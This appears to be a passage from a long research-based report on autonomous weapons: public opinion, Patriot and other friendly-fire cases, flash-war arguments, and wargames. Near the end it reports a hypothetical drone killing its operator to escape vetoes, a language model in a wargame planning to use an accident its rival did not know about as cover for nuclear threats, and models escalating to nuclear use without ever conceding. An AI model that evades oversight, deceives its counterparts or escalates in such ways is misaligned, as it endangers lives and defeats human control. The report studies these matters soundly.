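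Participants had to choose one drone, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. That makes opinion look more changeable than it might be in a real debate. About a third of participants still wanted a human pilot when the machine was much less likely to hit civilians, so their objection cannot be mainly about accidents.

Many people's choice between an autonomous and a piloted drone probably depends on which they think is safer. A separate group of 300 Americans guessed the risk of misidentifying a target without being given any figures. Their average guess was 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Those who thought the autonomous drone was safer were more likely to choose it, though people who guessed equal risks still tended to prefer the piloted one.

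Accountability mattered less. Telling participants that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not significantly change their choice. In another survey, of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone respondents preferred.

*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, extended this work to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. Information about risk affected people similarly in all four countries, and support was highest in China, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary by their institute, Peace Research Center Prague.

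An army can therefore win a lot of support by saying that its AI is more accurate than people. The Israeli military and Palantir have both said that their tools protect civilians, but outsiders cannot check these claims. The same experiments suggest that proof that an AI is less accurate than people would increase opposition. Such proof would require comparing the AI with a person doing the same job, and none of the known incidents provides a clear comparison.

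Some opponents would not care about such a comparison. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) sorts people by whether their view is a moral conviction and whether they care about the weapon's nature or its results. Two of the resulting groups, as named in an earlier draft (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020), are "moral instinct", who think a machine should never kill, however accurate it is, and "moral outcome", who might come to favour an autonomous weapon if it spared civilians. In two American surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common but that some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians.

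### Do people simply expect deaths in war?

One explanation for the weak reaction is that people expect deaths in war. When a missile kills a family, the war already seems to explain it, so fewer people look for a software fault than when a self-driving car runs over a pedestrian. This explanation fits the many deaths from drones with terminal guidance, which almost nobody counts as AI incidents.

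People can expect deaths in war and still care about them. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly varied the expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and weapon in imagined military strikes. The number of civilian casualties had the strongest influence on whether Americans approved. The Shehade bombing in 2002 caused an uproar in Israel even though it happened in the middle of a violent conflict, and the deaths at Minab were also major news. War seems to hide AI's role more than it hides the deaths.

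### Are the victims too distant?

The victims of these incidents were mostly foreigners to the poll respondents, and some were enemy soldiers. Few people outside Russia are likely to mourn the two soldiers whom Ukrainian drones reportedly killed near Bakhmut. A reader's comment under Carpenter's post quotes a result from a study of nuclear weapons by Press, Sagan and Valentino. Participants could choose a nuclear strike that would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians or a conventional one that would kill 100 but was half as likely to destroy the target. Of the participants, 52% were willing to approve the nuclear strike.

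Israel's reaction to Lavender suggests that hostility matters more than distance. Gaza borders Israel, but after the attack of 7 October, Lavender caused no uproar comparable to the one in 2002.

Zaporizhzhia is the hardest case for this explanation. The dead were civilians at a petrol station, in a country that many Westerners want to win, yet there is no sign in the polls that the incident alarmed them. In the four-country experiment, it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. But both versions involved an enemy, so the result is little evidence of how people react to innocent victims. A direct test would compare reactions to the same AI mistake when the victims are foreign and when they are from the participant's own town.

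### Does protecting soldiers outweigh the risk?

People may also put up with AI weapons because they keep soldiers out of danger. Horowitz's experiment supports this, and so does Carpenter's survey, in which most supporters of autonomous weapons wanted to protect their own forces and few mentioned foreign civilians.

But members of the military, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons even more than civilians did in that survey, according to Good Authority, a political science site. Families of active-duty service members were more supportive than the service members themselves, perhaps because they thought more about getting their relative home.

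Remotely piloted drones also protect soldiers. Participants in the Nigerian scenario read that either drone would keep UN troops out of harm's way, and 93% of those who read nothing about accident rates chose the remotely piloted one. Protecting soldiers is therefore a good reason to use drones but a weaker reason to let the drones choose targets, unless jamming makes remote control useless. The argument also applies poorly to Minab, where the missiles would have carried no crew whether or not Maven had recommended the school as a target.

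### Does a popular cause excuse the weapon?

People may forgive Ukraine for using weapons they would condemn elsewhere because it is defending itself against an invasion. *Examining public support for Ukraine’s defense against autocratic aggression*, by Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner, reports experiments in which 10,011 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Italy strongly endorsed Ukraine's sovereignty. The experiments were not about AI. In the nine-country survey, each extra point of distrust in Russia went with only about 0.05 points more support for military AI in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain.

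Sympathy for Ukraine could help explain the quiet response to its test of autonomous drones, but not the quiet response to a Russian drone that killed Ukrainians. Sympathy for Israel also doesn't easily explain the response to Lavender, because Israel's bombing of Gaza was deeply controversial in many of the countries where people read about the system. Of the explanations considered here, sympathy explains the fewest cases.

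### Have people got used to it?

There is no sign that opposition to autonomous weapons has fallen over the years, as it should have if the gradual spread of military AI had made people more comfortable with it. Amnesty International (2019) reported that 56% of people in 23 countries opposed these weapons in January 2017. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) gives 62% in 28 countries for December 2020, from a poll that the campaign for a ban commissioned. The set of countries changed, so the rise may not be real.

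American opinion of autonomous weapons seems to have changed little in nine years, even though drones transformed warfare in that time. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 48% to 38% among people asked the plain question in Horowitz's experiment, published in 2016, and by 48% to 39% in Gallup's 2025 poll. The questions and samples differed, so the close match is partly luck. In early 2026, ITIF also found little support for deploying AI-controlled weapons.

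Gradual change may instead have dulled people's attention. Each step from a piloted drone to an autonomous one was small, and it is hard to say which step deserved an outcry. News outlets announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon twice, in 2021 after the UN report on Libya and in June 2026 after the story about the Ukrainian test. When the New York Times reported on Zaporizhzhia that August, a reader who remembered the earlier headlines could easily have thought it was old news.

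## What happens when an automated weapon kills its own side?

When an automated weapon has killed its own side, armed forces have usually restricted it for a while, changed some of the training and kept the automation. They did this after the best-documented accidents of this kind, in which American Patriot missiles killed three British and American airmen in 2003. This reaction is milder than one might expect, because people accept AI weapons partly to protect soldiers. Fratricide, or mistakenly killing one's own or allied forces, is also easier to investigate than most of the cases so far, since the side that lost people often holds the weapon and its records.

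These accidents show how crews behave when a machine identifies targets for them, but they were not AI warning shots, because the Patriot systems of 2003 followed rules that engineers had written.

### How Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an air defence system with a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

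*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a Cold War system that the United States built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks Safeguard's logic suited a nuclear war but not the crowded, often ambiguous lower airspace that Patriot covers. The Army first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew too fast for a person to manage each step of the interception. The Army was delighted with the results. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on the mode, but it had no effect.

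Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. A Patriot system classified the second one as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. The rules allowed crews to fire at such missiles in self-defence, and the crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The aircraft's "identification friend or foe" system should have prevented this. A radar sends out a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the correct reply. The Tornado's system failed. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the transponder and said that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The British defence ministry also found that the identification system had failed, but The Register (2004) reports that it also pointed to "inexperienced US troops, heavily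 reliant on technology to make decisions". The Patriot crew lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado. The two accounts are compatible, though each government stressed the other's failings.

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until somebody switched a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

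In April, electromagnetic interference made a Patriot radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and did not know or forgot that the batteries under the headquarters' command were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier. The pilot, Nathan White, was killed instantly.

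The standby rule was meant to leave the final decision to fire to a person, but the officer operating under it fired a missile by accident. The AI Incident Database lists both shootdowns, and its title for this one describes a pilot killed "upon approval to fire", though if Hawley is right, nobody meant to approve the launch.

### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, examined the two shootdowns and a third incident in which an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the aircraft, which then bombed the battery's radar.

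The board cautioned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes, but it identified several shortfalls. The identification equipment had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. Air defence units also shared little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That design would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the board wanted operators in Iraq to have more control.

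Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said Patriot officers' ability to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training mainly to deal with ballistic missiles.

Hawley agrees about the training but is less confident that giving operators more control would work. He thinks people are very poor at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. They get bored, their skills fade, and when something goes wrong they have only seconds to work out what is happening. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control. He is no longer sure what training would be adequate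 for such a job.

Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because a large salvo of missiles would overwhelm a crew that tried to approve every shot. The board called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and almost certainly stopped every one. No attacking missile killed anybody in the coalition.

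### What changed after the shootdowns

Immediately after the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in combat, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Luckily, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at defended areas. The restriction was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

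The lasting changes were smaller. The Army added checks on decisions to fire and began teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question it. But it did not lengthen training much and kept moving people to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in tests of new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script.

An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers readied, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had taught them. The officer is a good candidate for Elish's "moral crumple zone", although giving that order without checking the mode was a real mistake.

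The public reaction is harder to measure. Newspapers covered the findings in 2004 and 2005, and SpaceNews reported that Patriots "were given too much autonomy". But people seem to have treated this as a problem with Patriot alone. In *Patriot missile* (2004), The Register followed up its story on the Tornado with readers' comments about Patriot's chequered record, which had worried people long before the war. An international campaign against killer robots did not begin until 2013.

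### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate system will mostly raise false alarms if there are very few enemies to find. Suppose 1,000 aircraft fly past a battery and five of them are hostile. The system flags 95% of hostile aircraft and only 1% of friendly ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Aircraft | Flagged as hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 5 | 4.75 |
| Friendly | 995 | 9.95 |
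| Total | 1,000 | 14.7 |

About two thirds of the flagged aircraft are friendly (9.95 out of 14.7), so firing on a flagged aircraft would usually be a mistake. But an operator who knows that the system misidentifies only one friendly aircraft in a hundred might reasonably trust it.

The same system's alarms would be very reliable in a mass attack. If 50 out of 100 objects were hostile, it would flag an average of 47.5 of them and 0.5 friendly aircraft, so only about 1% of its alarms would be false. An automatic mode designed for nuclear war could therefore be sensible in that setting and dangerous over Iraq, even with equally accurate software.

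In Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by far more than in the example. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio the Defense Science Board put at 4,000 to one. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. That is a very low error rate, although many of those flights would never have come near a Patriot. But by Hawley's count, those two shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriots' eleven engagements.

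An operator can help a lot, but only by checking the alarms properly instead of trusting them all. In the invented example, an operator who recognised nine out of ten wrongly flagged aircraft would leave about one friendly aircraft on the list alongside nearly five hostile ones. But the operator needs information that the machine does not have. If the software flags an aircraft because its transponder is broken, a person who checks the same transponder will make the same mistake.

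### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers at Lohatla, an army training centre in the Northern Cape. The gun, a computerised Oerlikon with two 35mm barrels, was one of eight in a line, 20 metres apart. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that technicians had just finished repairing the gun when it fired. The burst lasted an eighth of a second and also injured 15 people. It was the soldiers' first day of the exercise with live ammunition.

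A week after the accident, before anyone had established the cause, the technology site The Register ran the story under the headline *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007). The site asked whether a software glitch was to blame and described an officer who had reportedly risked her life trying to stop the "firing spree". The gun fired for an eighth of a second, which is too short for anyone to react, so if she did try to stop it, she must have started before it fired.

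The official inquiries blamed a mechanical fault. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that a board led by a retired general traced the accident to a lever for switching the gun between hand and motor control, which had failed where it met the mechanism that turns the gun from side to side. According to *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), the police reached the same conclusion, and both investigations ruled out negligence and software as causes. Engelbrecht also mentions an earlier failure of the same sort of pin abroad.

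Some people did not accept this. ITWeb reported that a critic named Young had seen the gun go out of control during trials. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition politician, pointed out in Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* that the gun had other safety pins, which should have kept it from pointing outside its firing area. His objection is fair, and the board's report might answer it, but the government did not publish the report when the board finished. Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) describes his party's complaint that Lekota had promised to hide nothing.

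The mechanical explanation is still the most likely. Two investigations arrived at it, a similar part had reportedly failed before, and someone had been working on the gun minutes earlier. If it is correct, a gun without a computer could have had the same accident, so Lohatla is weak evidence about the dangers of automation.

The army stopped firing all its 35mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly. Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reports that a soldiers' union demanded the withdrawal of all similar weapons until independent experts had certified them. Other training at Lohatla continued, according to the minister's statement, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). The political argument that followed was about negligence and secrecy, much as it might have been after an accident that didn't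 involve an automated weapon.

### Friendly fire in the Iran war

The United States has lost at least four fighter jets to apparent friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran, according to *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026). There is no public evidence that automation caused any of these losses.

Three of the jets, all F-15Es, went down over Kuwait on 2 March, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which sounded like a missile battery on the ground. The next day, the Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three, citing people familiar with the initial reports. Rogoway (2026), writing for the military news site TWZ, could not confirm this but found it plausible, because the damage to one jet and the survival of every crew suggested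 small missiles fired from behind.

In June, Iranian pilots claimed on state television that they had caused the confusion by flying into Kuwait to attack an American base (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). They had an obvious reason to boast, but they too said a Kuwaiti fighter had done the shooting.

New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the incident to AI three days after the losses, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It said most people suspected a Patriot, mentioned the report about the fighter, and acknowledged that we may never know whether software or a person was at fault. The essay offered no sign that AI was involved, and a pilot who fires three missiles at friendly jets is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. It is still reasonable to ask why the identification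 equipment did not protect three aircraft in a row.

The fourth jet was an F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports the military's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft", shortly after Iranian drone and missile attacks. The pilot ejected safely. According to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026), several outlets reported that an uncrewed boat then carried the pilot to safety. A robot's role in the rescue is therefore better documented than any role in the shootdown.

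Officials have not explained how the mistake happened or identified the other aircraft. *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (Frank, 2026) reports that the Pentagon will replace the phrase "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The Pentagon's chief spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said that the military owed its fighters "the most accurate terminology". The new term is arguably less accurate, since it would describe the strike on the school in Minab equally well.

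An earlier case looks more like the Patriot accidents. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile from Yemen's Houthi rebels. Both aviators survived. Abraham reports that the Navy's inquiry blamed insufficient joint training, poor internal checks and a lack of cohesion between units. Automation may have contributed, since warships rely heavily on it to track what is in the air, but those findings are mainly about people.

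Pilots also make such mistakes with little automation involved. In April 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. A list of accidents cannot show that automation makes fratricide more common, because that would require comparing similar units that use different amounts of automation.

### The drone that never killed its operator

The best-known story about an AI weapon attacking its own side describes a simulated US Air Force drone test that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing and operations for the Air Force, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, and it killed its operator because the operator's vetoes kept it from earning more. After the trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the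 communications tower that the operator used to reach it.

Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, but added that the outcome was plausible.

The story probably spread partly because it came from the colonel in charge of testing, whom reporters had good reason to believe. The timing helped too, because that same week hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The story resembled a film plot, so people who knew nothing about AI found it easy to picture. Many people who knew a lot about AI found it easy to believe because it also resembled a problem that researchers had been studying for years, in which an AI system finds a way to score points that its designers did not intend.

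Hamilton's story was also much simpler than a real accident. Explaining how a Patriot killed Nathan White means describing radar interference, standby launchers and an order that two groups of people understood differently. In Hamilton's story, the machine had a motive and the operator had done nothing wrong, so only the machine was to blame. Nobody had to wait for an inquiry either, whereas the British findings on the Tornado took more than a year.

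Coverage of Lohatla and Kuwait suggests that some writers look for a rogue machine before they know the cause. But although nine people actually died at Lohatla and the incident got a lurid headline, it never became as famous as Hamilton's drone story. One reason may be that it happened in 2007, when few people worried about AI. Another is that a gun with a broken part has no intentions, while the drone in Hamilton's story understood that a person was in its way and killed them.

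The correction also left much of the story unchanged. A careful reader would stop believing that a simulated drone had attacked its operator, but would still learn that the officer in charge of testing thought one might.

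## Could autonomous systems start or widen a war by accident?

Autonomous systems could plausibly start a deadly clash by accident, but the clash would probably become a war only if people chose to keep fighting. Historians know of no war that started this way, so most of the evidence comes from wargames, in which people or AI models act out a crisis.

After Patriot missiles killed friendly airmen in 2003, American commanders could restrict every Patriot battery. An accident between rivals is harder to contain because each side controls only its own weapons.

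### The flash war argument

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned of a "flash war", in which an error in one country's automated defences sets off attacks and counter-attacks too fast for people to stop. Both that paper and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compare this to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and turned an ordinary fall in US share prices into a brief collapse. Unlike the market's losses, deaths in a flash war could not be reversed.

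The argument has four premises:

1. Two rival armed forces field systems that react faster than people can.
2. Each side's systems respond to what the other side's systems do.
3. Neither side can predict how the two will interact.
4. Leaders find out too late to stop the fighting.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the most extreme version. In its scenario, millions of drones guard the borders between hostile countries, and leaders who want to look tough program them to respond more harshly to intruders. One border violation triggers a response that crosses a more serious boundary, and so on, until a world war kills almost everybody. By then, governments have already handed nearly all control to the drones, which no government has done in reality.

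### Ten minutes in a contested sea

In this invented example, two countries, North and South, claim the same reef. A northern frigate has its air defences on automatic because southern drones have been flying close to it for days. South has loitering munitions that circle near its drones and are programmed to attack any radar that guides a shot at one. A missile battery on North's coast fires automatically at any ship that attacks North's fleet.

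| Time | What happens | How a person could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A southern surveillance drone develops a fault and turns towards the frigate. | Its operator could crash it into the sea. |
| 09:01 | The frigate's software mistakes it for an attack drone and shoots it down. | A sailor could override the software, with about 40 seconds to decide. |
| 09:02 | Two loitering munitions dive at the frigate's radar. One gets through and kills six sailors. | A southern officer could refuse permission, if the rules required it. |
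| 09:04 | The coastal battery fires four missiles at the ship that launched the munitions. | A northern officer could refuse permission, if the rules required it. |
| 09:10 | One missile hits the ship and kills 40 sailors. | Northern officers could have told the missiles to self-destruct in flight, if they were able to. |
| 09:12 | Each headquarters hears that the other side attacked first. | Commanders could switch their remaining weapons to manual and telephone the other side. |
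| 09:40 | The two heads of government meet their advisers. | They could stop fighting and investigate. |

In this example, software starts three attacks without anyone approving them at the time. But people made the important decisions earlier, when they wrote the rules. If South had required an officer to approve attacks on radars, the incident would probably have ended with the loss of one drone, even with the frigate's air defences on automatic.

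### Do the premises hold?

Some systems react faster than people. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation lists cyber defence programs, devices that shoot down rockets fired at tanks, and missile defences on ships. It expects slower systems, such as loitering munitions, to be more common, and people usually have time to approve what those do. A report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes a broader worry that AI will speed up all of warfare until people cannot keep up. Some Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar".

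War moves more slowly than automated trading because weapons have to travel to their targets. Programs can trade shares in milliseconds, but a missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover 90 kilometres, which leaves time for a telephone call but not for much of an investigation.

It is less clear that fielded weapons respond to each other in the way the argument requires. Most of the fastest systems are defensive. If two ships both have guns that shoot down incoming missiles, neither gun gives the other anything to shoot at. A flash war requires both sides to have weapons that attack automatically in response to the other side's machines. The Harpy comes close because it will attack a radar that an air defence system has switched on automatically, but a person has to launch the Harpy first.

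The premise that neither side can predict how their systems will interact is easier to accept. The US Army could test Patriot among its own aircraft and still failed to foresee how it would shoot some of them down. No army can test its software against a rival's real software, because the rival keeps it secret.

Unpredictable exchanges can also end on their own. If each automated attack provokes half an attack in response on average, one mistaken attack would lead to two in total, counting itself (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …). If each provokes 0.9 attacks, the total is ten. If each provokes more than one, the exchange can keep growing until the weapons run out or somebody switches them off. Neither side could calculate this average in advance, because it depends on both sides' rules, but either could lower it by requiring approval for more of its own attacks.

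Leaders can still prevent a war even if they learn of the fighting too late to save anyone who dies in the first few minutes. In the example, 46 sailors are dead before either head of government has met anyone, but the destruction of one ship does not oblige anybody to destroy another. Automatic pauses could also help. In the Flash Crash, an exchange's computers paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Armed forces could similarly limit a weapon to one attack until an officer resets it. But a navy that does this could lose a ship to another navy whose weapons do not pause.

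### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

The research organisation RAND published a wargame in 2020 about a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies had all deployed many AI systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives this account of how it went:

1. The United States launched a cyber attack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, with limited effect.
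2. The United States and Japan held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to be fully autonomous. China just watched.
3. On instructions from its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
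5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. They responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The American side said that if the game had continued, it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

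RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Nothing in these six steps looks much like a flash war, so RAND may have based this on details missing from the foundation's account. The players seem to have escalated mainly because they misunderstood each other and felt free to attack machines. The fully autonomous missile defences came closest to what the flash war argument describes, and they caused no incident.

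The game is better evidence that AI can make a government's intentions hard to read. Placing a lone destroyer outside one port might have made sense by the calculations of the software that proposed it, but the Americans could not infer from it what China wanted. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

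RAND thought escalation was less likely when people made the decisions and most of the forces in danger were uncrewed, as was roughly true of the American and Japanese side in the game. It thought escalation was much more likely when machines made the decisions and people were in danger, as on the Chinese side. But the safer arrangement also left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves, which gives a military planner a reason to choose the more dangerous one. A single game cannot show how often any of this would happen.

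### When the other side shoots down a drone

Uncrewed weapons might make escalation less likely because governments care less about losing them. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested this with 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team had half an hour to plan an American response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a similar aircraft whose crew of four had all died.

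None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crew would be one in 35. The players' conversations also suggest that the type of aircraft mattered. An officer on a crewed-aircraft team said, "The gloves are off," while one on a drone team said, "We are not going to war over a Predator."

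Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers, who also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. They did so even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyber attack.

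However, these results cover the loss of a machine, but the worst accidents would involve a machine killing people. In the contested-sea example, they are a reason to expect South's leaders to stay calm about the drone, but not about the 40 sailors. The game's players were also all American and never faced an opposing team.

Governments may also take more risks with drones because losing one matters less. UNIDIR (2023) warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. If drones made clashes three times as common and each clash half as likely to lead to war, the overall risk of war would rise by 50%.

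### Experts and models respond to an accident

One wargame began with an automated weapon killing people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) asked 107 national security experts in 21 teams to advise the US president during a crisis near Taiwan, where small Chinese militia boats were harassing an American aircraft carrier group. The teams had to decide whether a new AI defence system should fire by itself, which would make it 25–30% more effective, or only with a person's approval.

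In the second half of the game, the system fired on the boats and caused many casualties. Some teams then learned that China had called for calm, and others learned that it was moving to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan. The experts' responses depended on what China did, which fits the view that people still have important choices after a machine's mistake. But every team played the United States, whose weapon had made the mistake, so nobody played the side that had to decide whether to retaliate.

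The researchers also had two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, simulate teams of players. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for eight. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the experts to let the weapon fire by itself. After the accident, neither model's choices were clearly more or less aggressive overall than the experts' choices.

Lamparth and colleagues found that describing all the simulated players as strict pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the models chose. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with each other, even when told that they had to debate. A real president's advisers may be wrong, but they argue with each other, and their advice depends on who they are.

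### Language models in command

The worry about a flash war is that weapons react too fast. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions a different worry, that defence planners could come to rely on AI recommendations that fail in unfamiliar situations. Several studies have explored this by having language models run imaginary countries.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study, but it is now mostly of historical interest because its models are several generations old. In each run, eight simulated countries, all controlled by the same model, chose from 27 actions over 14 turns. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, ten times each. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

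No model reduced tensions significantly in any scenario. In the scenario without an initial attack, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in around 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did.

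*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate test, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced these three as well. The test consisted of 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

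| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose any. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A government that tested it only in crises without deadlines could have concluded that it was cautious.

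Payne also built accidents into the game. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised attack. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident moved it up from a lower level of nuclear escalation.

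Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. In one game, Claude reasoned that an accident its rival did not know about could provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats. A government that wants to avoid war after a malfunction should do nearly the opposite, but the game's design also made honesty difficult, because the rival had no way to check what it was told.

### What can these simulations show?

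In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) doubt that the models themselves cause the escalation. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In their game, AI models ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models avoided war, even after one country received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

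League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list. League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times while varying the goals and the way players choose moves, which would be a fairly inexpensive way to settle the question.

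They also report that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of Payne's simulations, which is higher than the rate for any of the three models. The figures are compatible if the 95% counts every game in which at least one side used such weapons.

League and Dawson point out that repeating a simulation does not remove a bias in the model or the rules. In their Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened. A model that reproduces history could be a poor guide to an unprecedented crisis.

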